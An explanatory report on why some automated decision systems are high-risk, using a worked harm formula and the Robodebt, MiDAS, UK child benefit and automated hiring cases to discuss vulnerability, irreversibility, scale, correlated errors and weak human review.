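# What makes an automated decision system high-risk: vulnerable people, sensitive data, irreversible harm, scale, and weak human control

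## What makes one automated decision system riskier than another

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation that a human decision-maker uses. Public agencies use these systems to decide who gets a benefit or may enter the country, employers use them to sort job applications, lenders to grant or refuse credit, and insurers to decide how much medical care to pay for. Some systems use machine learning to derive rules from past records, while others follow fixed rules that people wrote. The technique often makes little difference to the person affected, because a wrong rule in a spreadsheet can stop someone's income just as a badly trained model can.

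Every automated decision system makes mistakes, but its error rate alone is a poor measure of its risk. Suppose two systems each get one decision in twenty wrong. A shop uses one to choose which customers receive a discount voucher, and a city uses the other to choose which families lose their housing support. A customer who wrongly misses a voucher will probably never know, but a family that wrongly loses its support may be out of its home before anyone looks at the file again. The difference in risk comes from who the people are, what data the system uses, whether anyone can undo the damage, how many people the system reaches, and whether somebody notices the mistake in time.

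### Full and partial automation

A fully automated system makes decisions without an employee looking at the case. For example, when someone applies online for a small loan, the software may compare her income and credit record with the lender's criteria and refuse her within seconds. A partially automated system contributes to a decision that a person makes. A caseworker reviewing a claim for disability benefit, for instance, might see a fraud-risk score of 82 out of 100 beside the documents. She still decides whether to pay the claim, but the score may determine which claims she investigates and how sceptically she reads them.

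Canada's federal rules on automated decisions apply even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. They cover software that supplies only a score, a summary or one intermediate finding in a longer series. The guide's examples include a résumé filter that picks candidates for interview and a tool that recommends approving or denying a benefit. It excludes clerical checks, plain calculations and clear statutory criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. Excluding an age check is easy to defend, but excluding calculations in general is harder, because a formula can contain an assumption about people's lives that isn't in the law. A broader definition that includes calculations is therefore safer for assessing harm.

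### Impact factors and control factors

An impact factor is a feature that makes an error more harmful. There are four: vulnerable people, sensitive data, irreversibility and scale.

People are vulnerable if an error would hurt them more than others, or if they are less able to contest it, because of poverty, age, illness, disability, legal status or dependence on the decision-maker. For example, a payment that arrives a month late puts a household without savings behind on the rent, but is only an annoyance to a household that has them.

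Sensitive data is information, such as a person's health, ethnicity, religion or criminal record, that the law protects more strictly or that can lead to discrimination. Removing it from a system does not always remove its influence, because the system may still use a proxy, which is a permitted data field that carries much of the same information. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity.

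A harm is irreversible to the extent that it remains after someone corrects the decision. If a system wrongly stops a benefit, back-payment returns the money but not a flat the claimant lost in the meantime.

Scale is the number of people a system reaches. A hundred officials who misjudge cases tend to do so in different ways, but when software applies one faulty rule or model to every case, it produces a correlated error, a mistake that recurs in all similar cases.

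Control factors determine whether anyone catches and corrects an error. Explanation means telling people what the system decided and why, challenge means giving them a way to object, and human review means having a member of staff check the output before it takes effect. Explanation and challenge make up most of contestability, which is an affected person's practical ability to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it put right. The ability must be practical because a statutory right of appeal does little for someone who never received the decision letter, or whose letter gives no reason they could dispute.

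Automated decision systems also differ in how closely people oversee them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person in the loop has a fair chance of noticing that a single claimant was wrongly refused, while a person over the loop has almost none. Even a reviewer in the loop needs the power to override the system's output and must be able to use it in practice. The same text calls for reviewers to know they may override the system, train on cases where its output is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and suffer no career penalty for slowing the work down.

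Psychological tendencies can also weaken human oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this leads users to overlook problems that the system failed to flag and to act on wrong advice. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a system less after coming to expect it to be right. A review of empirical studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as is common in busy offices.

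Any judgement of risk should consider impact factors and control factors together. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asks for formal and fail-safe oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. An organisation needs a way to rank harms before it can apply that advice.

### Severity in human-rights guidance

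Guidance for companies on human rights already contains such a ranking. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set out three criteria for the severity of an impact: scale, scope and irremediable character. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in June 2011, but they are not legally binding in themselves. A later UN interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines "scale" as how grave the impact is and "scope" as how many individuals it affects. But most writing about software, like the list of impact factors above, uses "scale" for the number of people affected.

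Irremediability covers any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the harm. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can do this. Delay can also make harm harder to remedy. The United Nations guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers who are harder to reinstate after a long delay because they have moved away to look for other jobs.

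One characteristic is enough to make an impact severe. If a system wrongly ended essential care for a dozen patients, the impact would be severe because of its gravity, even though few people were affected. According to the UN guide, graver and wider impacts are often harder to remedy, so an impact that meets one criterion tends to meet others. The guide also gives severity priority over probability, so low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact a lower priority. Ordinary risk management multiplies the two, which can rank an unlikely disaster below a likely nuisance. The risk in question is the risk to people, which the guide separates from any risk to the company. Checklists for automated decision systems have since borrowed from these criteria.

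### A simple model of harm

A short formula makes it easier to see how the factors act on one another. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers, and has no official standing:

**harm = N × e × (1 − h) × s × [1 − a(1 − r)]**

- N is the number of decisions.
- e is the error rate.
- h is the share of errors that a reviewer stops before they take effect.
- s is the harm that one error does, in arbitrary units.
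- a is the share of the remaining errors that an appeal later corrects.
- r is the share of the harm that such a correction cannot undo.

N × e is the number of wrong outputs, and multiplying by (1 − h) gives the number that reach somebody. Multiplying by s converts that number into harm. The square bracket then subtracts the harm that appeals repair. Appeals succeed for a share a of the errors, and each success undoes a share (1 − r) of the damage, so appeals remove a(1 − r) of the total.

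Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong, which gives 5,000 errors. Reviewers stop half of these, and each of the 2,500 that reach people does one unit of harm. Appeals correct a fifth of those 2,500 errors and undo 90% of the harm from each, leaving 2,050 units. The table keeps the number of decisions (N), the error rate (e) and the harm per error (s) fixed and varies the rest.

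| Stopped by review (h) | Corrected on appeal (a) | Beyond repair (r) | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2,050 |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 3,690 |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 4,410 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 1,260 |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 4,140 |

When h drops from 50% to 10% because reviewers catch fewer errors, harm rises by 80%, to 3,690 units, even though the software is as accurate as before. If most of the decision's effects also survive correction, so that r is 90%, the total reaches 4,410. With no appeals at all, it would be 4,500.

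The last two rows show the effect of a better appeal system. Where most of the harm is reversible, raising a from 20% to 80% cuts the total by about two-thirds, from 3,690 units to 1,260. Where most of the harm is irreversible, the same large increase cuts the total by only 6%, from 4,410 to 4,140, and even an appeal system that corrected every error would leave 4,050. Restoring reviewers' catch rate to 50% would reduce it much further, to 2,450. An appeals procedure is therefore a weak defence of a decision that is hard to reverse. Such decisions have to be checked before they take effect.

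Vulnerability raises s, because the same error does more damage to somebody with less to fall back on, and lowers a, because that person is less likely to appeal successfully. The United Nations principles list lack of awareness, language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal as barriers to using complaint procedures. They also note that groups at risk of marginalisation often face additional obstacles in court. In the case with good appeals and reversible harm, the total is 1,260 units. Tripling the harm per error raises it to 3,780. If the people concerned also find it harder to appeal, so that a falls from 80% to 20%, the total reaches 11,070, nearly nine times the starting figure.

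Sensitive data have no separate term in the formula, but they can concentrate errors on one group, which an average error rate hides. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 people belong to a minority with the higher harm and weaker appeals just described (s = 3, a = 20%), while for everybody else s is 1 and a is 80%. Both h and r stay at 10%. If the 5,000 errors fall evenly, total harm is 2,241 units. If the system uses nationality, or a proxy for it, and 2,000 of the errors fall on the minority, the overall error rate is still 5%, but the minority's rate is 20%, against about 3.3% for the rest, and total harm more than doubles to 5,184 units.

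*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives a similar formula, in which expected loss is the probability that the system fails, multiplied by the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation and by the average severity of that harm. The first term corresponds to e, the second to (1 − h), and the third to s and the square bracket together. In the paper's example, a lender decides 1,000 credit applications a month, with a failure rate of 3% and a loss of $50,000 for each failure that does harm. If 85% of failures go through unchecked, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers catch 85% of them, it is $225,000, so a review team costing $100,000 a month reduces the expected loss by $1,050,000.

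The paper describes the example as stylised, and its catch rate of 85% is an assumption. A less obvious problem is that the $50,000 covers only the lender's losses from regulatory fines, legal costs and damage to reputation. Harm to an applicant wrongly refused a loan affects that figure only if she sues, attracts a regulator or makes the news, and the people least able to contest a decision are the least likely to do any of these. A lender could therefore follow the calculation correctly and conclude that errors against vulnerable applicants cost little. The UN distinction between risk to people and risk to the company guards against this mistake, which is why s in the illustrative formula stands for harm to the person.

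### Limits of the model

The terms often change together, although multiplying them treats them as independent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Improving a system may therefore make its reviewers less effective. In the first row of the table, cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% would reduce harm from 2,050 units to 820 if nothing else changed. If reviewers relax and h falls from 50% to 10%, harm falls only to 1,476 units, less than half the expected reduction.

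Other terms are also linked. A larger N with the same staff means less time for each case, which probably lowers h. Slow appeals raise r, as in the example of the dismissed workers. Srivastava and Sah make their own independence assumption, that the level of automation does not affect the failure rate, but they concede that it may not hold for their main case, Knight Capital. They suggest that the trading firm's high level of automation may have discouraged careful testing of the faulty trading software that lost it $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

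Reviewers can also create errors by overturning correct outputs, but neither h nor the rest of the formula accounts for these errors. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, points out that human intervention sometimes worsens results, because some decision-makers accept every suggestion and others reject suggestions on principle. If a reviewer wrongly overturned 3% of 95,000 correct outputs, that would create 2,850 new errors, more than the 2,500 stopped at a catch rate of 50%.

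It is also hard to measure all harm in a single unit. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) stresses that legal risk includes immaterial harm, such as loss of privacy, and affects aspects of life that are hard to quantify, such as dignity and autonomy. It proposes structured qualitative reasoning about which rights a given use promotes or damages. Even where a number seems reasonable, adding up units treats ten people who lose a thousand each as equal to ten thousand people who lose one each, and the UN criteria give reason to doubt that equivalence. Official schemes use cruder but more workable methods. Some use an impact assessment, which is a structured examination of a system's likely harms and safeguards, usually made before the system is used. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, for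 example, converts a score into one of four impact levels. European Union law lists particular uses as high-risk.

The formula also leaves out a system's benefits, such as paying a claimant correctly in a day instead of two months, and the errors of whatever the system replaced. Suppose officials working without software get 10% of the same 100,000 decisions wrong, supervisors stop half of those errors, and appeals work as in the first row of the table. The total is 4,100 units, which is more than the 3,690 from the automated system with inattentive reviewers. Whether to automate depends on the difference between two such totals, and the software's error rate only partly determines one of them.

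## Robodebt in Australia: one wrong calculation repeated at scale

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme the Australian government used to calculate and collect supposed social security overpayments between July 2015 and November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, ran the programme. Its central calculation was a simple division. The government used this calculation to unlawfully claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Justice Murphy's 2021 Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme.

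### How income averaging created false debts

The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, which recipients reported to Centrelink. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) held records from employers showing a person's total pay over a longer period, such as a year. The software divided the ATO total evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department treated the gap as a sign of overpayment.

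Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each fortnight on benefits, and the software calculates a false debt for all 13. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), the debt would be A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total.

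Averaging also understates her income by A$1,000 in each fortnight she worked. But she received no benefit in those fortnights, so the understatement does not reduce her calculated debt.

The table compares her with two other people who have the same A$26,000 on their tax records.

| Person | Actual earnings | Reported while on benefit | Averaged income | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year worker | A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | A$0 (true) | A$1,000 | False debt |
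| Steady worker who reports her pay | A$1,000 for 26 fortnights | A$1,000 (true) | A$1,000 | No debt, correctly |
| Steady worker who hides his pay | A$1,000 for 26 fortnights | A$0 (false) | A$1,000 | Real debt |

The half-year worker and the man who hides his pay look the same in this comparison because both have A$26,000 for the year and no reported earnings while on benefit. Payslips or bank statements could have separated them, but better software could not, because an annual total does not show when somebody earned the money.

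Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work, for which an average is usually wrong. Australia has amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients to take part-time and casual jobs, according to Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog. The error therefore fell most heavily on people who had taken the kind of work the government encouraged.

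The court's declaration covers decisions in which the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government relied solely on averaged ATO data to assume that a person had earned more than she reported. It does not rule out averaging where the government had other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence that she earned a constant wage. The legal defect was therefore the missing evidence, which the Department had previously employed people to look for.

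### How the checks failed

The Department and the ATO had been matching data for years before Robodebt began. When the data showed a discrepancy, staff reviewed selected files by hand, as the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) explains. The new measure was to cover some 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to Royal Commission text reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. At an assumed two hours a file, checking them all would have taken about 1,000 years of staff time, and the proposal depended on avoiding that work.

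Instead, the Department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, and if they did not supply enough information, it decided that they owed the money. This reversed the burden of proof. The evidence was often old because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier. People who had moved house or were too ill to deal with the letter were treated as if they had no defence.

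The Department then took repayments out of later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. It relied on recipients to catch its errors, but Murphy pointed out that many would find it hard to understand or challenge a debt, and that many could hardly afford to repay one.

In late 2014, before the scheme started, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Policy staff warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, documented these warnings, and Justice Beach (2026) quotes its findings at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

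In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, received a briefing that included the advice that the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks officials had drafted a budget proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. The Royal Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he took the proposal forward without asking why the legal position had reversed. The government expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

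Appeals did not stop the scheme either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in numerous cases, but each win cancelled only that person's debt, and the Department kept using averaging for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended a system to bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior staff, and recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security. These recommendations suggest how officials could overlook a series of losses. Without publication, claimants also could not easily discover that others had already won on the same point.

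The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. It also found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated the scheme and might have exposed the problem, but the Royal Commission found that deception involving the Department of Social Services influenced the Ombudsman's report.

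### Refunds, court cases and compensation

The government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. A class action began the same month, and during the case the government admitted that these debts had no proper legal basis. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. It promised to refund about that amount, separately from any settlement, according to *Robodebt class action settlement approved*, an account of the case by the law firm Maurice Blackburn.

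In June 2021 Murphy approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of the refunds. He called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022, then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to the possibility. Even people with lawyers and a court case could not contest the scheme properly, because the government held the evidence.

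Beach set the 2021 orders aside on 23 June 2026 and approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to the A$112 million. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, from which a litigation funder receives A$35 million. The rest covers legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. No court tried the misfeasance claim, although Beach thought it was stronger for the period from 2017 onwards.

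People who repaid an unlawful debt can generally receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. Those who never repaid one can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for a fixed payment can instead ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, plus separate amounts for other losses. Beach accepted that many documented deaths were connected to Robodebt claims. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death, if they were close to the person who died.

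### Why a shared rule differs from scattered mistakes

Averaging produced correlated errors, which cancel out less than the scattered mistakes of officials working by hand. Suppose officials assess 10,000 debts and each figure is wrong by A$500, at random too high or too low. The overcharges and undercharges largely cancel out, leaving a typical net error of A$50,000 (A$500 times the square root of 10,000). If one rule overcharges everybody by A$500, the total is A$5 million, a hundred times as much. The gap widens as the system handles more cases, because the total from a shared error grows in proportion to the number of cases, while the typical net error from scattered mistakes grows only with its square root.

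But this calculation understates the harm from human officials' errors, because those errors cancel only in the government's accounts. A person who pays A$500 too much gains nothing when a stranger pays A$500 too little. The more important difference for the people affected is that a shared rule can make every error go against them, as averaging did for anyone who had worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest.

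Errors repeated across cases can also be harder to notice from inside an agency. If two officials treat similar claimants differently, a supervisor who compares the files has a reason to ask which official is right. When software makes the same error in both cases, the files show no such difference, and the supervisor can easily mistake consistency for accuracy.

However, a single change can correct a shared error everywhere. Retraining thousands of officials is slow, and some will keep making the old mistake. The Department of Human Services needed only to stop raising debts without evidence of what a person had earned in the relevant fortnights. It could also have learned of the problem in every similar case from a single tribunal decision against averaging, whereas a decision about one official's misreading of a payslip would have revealed little about other cases.

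### How long the correction took

Robodebt is a poor example of that advantage. About five years passed between the lawyers' first doubts and the end of averaging as the sole basis for debts. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or revised the scheme nearly three years before averaging ended. If the Department had raised debts at a steady rate from July 2015 to November 2019, about two-thirds of them would date from after the start of 2017. The real share was probably higher, because the online system came into general use only in September 2016. Prompt action at the beginning of 2017 would therefore have spared most of the people affected.

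Because the debts shared one calculation, the error was technically easy to correct, but the government also had a strong reason to defend it, which likely explains the delay. Conceding that averaging was unlawful put all the debts based on it in doubt, along with the savings in the budget, whereas conceding one official's mistake would have lost the agency only one debt. Rules that require an agency to act on a tribunal loss, or an outside body with the power to suspend a system, would matter more here than the ability to edit the software quickly.

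The government could refund the money in bulk because its own records showed who had paid, but it could not tell from them who had borrowed at high interest or become ill. Those harms have to be assessed individually, and the payment scheme may cost about A$520 for each of the roughly 116,000 people who had registered. Beach expects it to finish paying individual claims by the end of July 2028, 13 years after Robodebt began. One objector to the settlement complained that people in severe hardship had often been unable to get medical help or keep records at the time, and would struggle to prove their losses now.

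### Michigan's fraud findings and UK child benefit

In 2013, the US state of Michigan automated its search for unemployment benefit fraud with a system called MiDAS. A later state review examined roughly 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without any staff involvement and found about 93% of them wrong. That error rate applies only to those findings. An accusation of fraud does more damage than a claim for repayment because it labels the person dishonest.

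In 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority that also pays child benefit, suspended payments to parents who its data wrongly suggested had left the country. Polish Express, citing The Guardian, reports that 17,048 of 23,794 parents under investigation (72%) were entitled to the money, just over 1,100 were not, and more than 5,500 cases were still open. Entitled parents made up about 94% of resolved cases. One parent lost the benefit after missing a flight because a child had a seizure at check-in. Another had gone abroad to collect her husband's remains, and the records did not show her return.

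When fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate system can produce high percentages like these. Suppose a million families receive a benefit and 1% of them are not entitled to it. A check that correctly flags 90% of those 10,000 families and wrongly flags only 2% of the other 990,000 will produce 9,000 correct flags and 19,800 false ones. Nearly 70% of the flagged families are innocent, even though the check gives the right answer for about 98% of all families.

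The harm from a false flag therefore depends on what the agency does with it. HMRC could have used the same list to ask families for information while it went on paying them, and a false flag would have caused a parent only some lost time and worry. Because HMRC suspended payments first, wrongly flagged families went without the money while it investigated. Under Robodebt, the government likewise claimed debts before it had evidence for them, but the calculation was also wrong in principle for anyone with uneven earnings. Better data on border crossings would have reduced the errors in the British checks, whereas even a perfectly accurate annual tax record would not have made averaging a valid method for these earners.

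### Australian reforms since Robodebt

The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automation. Under Recommendation 17.1, the government would consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review and plain-language information about how each system works. Agencies would also make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. That scrutiny could have exposed Robodebt early, because even a one-sentence description of averaging reveals the flaw. Under Recommendation 17.2, a body would monitor and audit automated decisions.

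The government accepted both recommendations but has not implemented them, according to a speech by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, reported in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. In July 2026, the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make with personal information (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*).

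Meanwhile, parliament has authorised more automation. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities, and a 2026 bill to reform it allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations", which the bill's explanatory memorandum defines as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a strongly critical article, reports that both houses passed the bill in August and that it received royal assent on the 20th. Before the bill passed, Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that an automated NDIS decision would be harder to review.

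Robodebt's opponents could show that income averaging was wrong because the statute required actual fortnightly income. There is no such benchmark for judging how much help somebody needs to wash and dress. If software allocates slightly too little help to everyone with a certain condition, the error may be as widespread as Robodebt's and much harder to prove.

It is easier to make someone legally responsible for an automated decision than to ensure that someone scrutinises it. The federal Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) explains that legislation typically treats an automated decision as the decision of a named person, usually a minister or senior official. This gives a claimant somebody to hold responsible, but that person may never have seen the case.

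Chaney introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 that would set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. It would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, and to let staff override the result in high-risk cases. It would also create a public register of systems under the Ombudsman. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX's page tracking the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would also prevent the automation of discretionary judgements, with some exceptions. That would conflict with the approach of the new NDIS law.

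*Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), the policy paper behind the bill, suggests three signs that a use is high-risk: a significant impact on a person's rights, a high degree of complexity, or minimal human oversight. Any one could be enough. Robodebt would have met the first and third but not the second, because its calculation was simple. A test that relied on technical complexity would therefore have missed it. The criteria do not mention scale or irreversibility, so a system that made small errors against a million people might pass as low-risk.

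The paper also argues that rules written only for AI would leave a large gap. The federal policy on responsible use of AI requires impact assessments for AI tools, but most automated decisions in government use fixed rules instead. These include the decisions made by Robodebt and by a current aged care tool that assessors could not override. Kate Chaney MP's proposal covers both AI and fixed-rule systems. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support her bill because it is developing its own safeguards, on which the Attorney-General's Department was still consulting in September.

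## Automated hiring: one screening model used by many employers

Robodebt repeated one error across a single agency's cases. In hiring, an error can also spread between organisations, because many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used software from one vendor, HireVue, in May 2023. Someone who loses a benefit has to challenge the agency that stopped it, but a rejected job applicant can usually try another employer. This protects applicants much less if the next employer uses the same model, which may reject them for the same reason. They may then wrongly believe that two employers judged them independently.

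### How screening tools sort applicants

A typical tool first parses the CV, turning its text into fields such as job titles, dates and skills. It scores the applicant by comparing those fields with the job advertisement or with a profile of people already doing the job. It then ranks the applicants or divides them at a cut-off, and a recruiter sees the results on a dashboard. A mistake at one step carries through to the next. If the parser misreads a date and creates a two-year gap in someone's career, the scoring step treats the gap as real.

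Other tools rely on tests. The vendor pymetrics had applicants play short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model recommended applicants whose play resembled the employees', but they were not necessarily the people who would do the job best.

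Employers mostly use such tools early, before an applicant has spoken to anyone, according to the *Key findings* of a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Some employers also ask yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the UK, and automatically remove anyone who gives the wrong answer. A recruiter usually gets involved after the scoring, when there may be too many applications to read. Positions in the pymetrics data received 2,404 applications on average. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person about five weeks.

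### Independent and shared errors

Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects a qualified applicant with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten employers reject the same person is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million, so on average fewer than one of the 100,000 would be rejected everywhere. If all ten employers use one model that gives the same answer every time, applying to ten gives a person no better chance than applying to one, and about 30,000 people are rejected everywhere.

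| How the ten employers screen | Probability that all ten are wrong | Qualified people shut out, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent methods | 0.3¹⁰ | 0.6 |
| Five share a model, five are independent | 0.3⁶ | 73 |
| Two independent models, five employers each | 0.3² | 9,000 |
| One model for all ten | 0.3 | 30,000 |

The expected number of wrongful rejections is 300,000 in every row, and each employer has an error rate of 30%. An employer could not tell from its own records whether the people it wrongly rejected had found work elsewhere or been rejected everywhere.

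Real systems lie between these extremes. Employers can configure the same product differently or have the vendor train a separate model on their own staff, which makes their errors less alike. But employers that share no software can still make the same mistakes, as when ten recruiters all distrust a gap in a CV. Suppose half of 100,000 applicants face a 50% chance of wrongful rejection at each employer and the other half face 10%. The average is still 30%, but even if ten employers decide separately, about 49 people would be wrongly rejected by all of them, compared with 0.6 if every applicant faced a 30% chance.

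### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), which is mainly about the quality of the people hired. If two firms hire in turn from one pool using the same ranking, the second firm gets the next applicant on the list. If the second firm assesses the applicants itself, it may find a good one who was ranked too low. Each firm may still prefer the shared algorithm because it is more accurate than the firm's own recruiters, yet the two firms together can end up with weaker staff than if both had relied on their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen under a wide range of standard assumptions, but not that it always does.

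In their 2022 article *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may not be a serious wrong, but that the same arbitrary rule becomes one when it excludes a person from much of the job market. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave the name outcome homogenisation to the pattern in which the same people get the same result from many decision-makers. They proposed that systems that shared components, such as training data, would produce more of it, even if the finished products differed. They acknowledged that hiring managers often agreed with one another before employers used algorithms.

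### Measuring how often models fail the same people

The pymetrics data gave researchers their first chance to follow real applicants across employers using the same vendor's software. Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software rejected 41.8% of applications on average. It rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If the rejections had been independent, these figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The paper's own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows that more people were rejected from every position than chance would produce. The 10% figure is much more reliable than the often-quoted 4%, because it covers 35,712 people, while only 522 applied to exactly ten positions and about 21 of them were rejected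 from all ten.

Few of these people were screened by exactly the same model at two companies. More often, different models used the same stored game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. This fits the idea that shared components are enough to make outcomes similar.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Total rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance predicted. But Kline's team had made the fictitious CVs equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Some people rejected by every pymetrics model may have suited few of the jobs, and the data contain no independent measure of their ability. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the pattern came from the software.

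The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people do not apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to positions that overlapped with their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

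Choosing a different vendor may not avoid the problem, because different products may contain language models with similar weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that models would not look alike merely because both were accurate.

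| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. If every employer buys the best model available, each may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may fall more often on the same people.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with human ones. The models tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction. This is weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results, because a mistaken human rating would make all the models look wrong together. In a simulation with 20 employers, each of which picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Choosing interviewees at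 random would have left out only 0.3%. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject.

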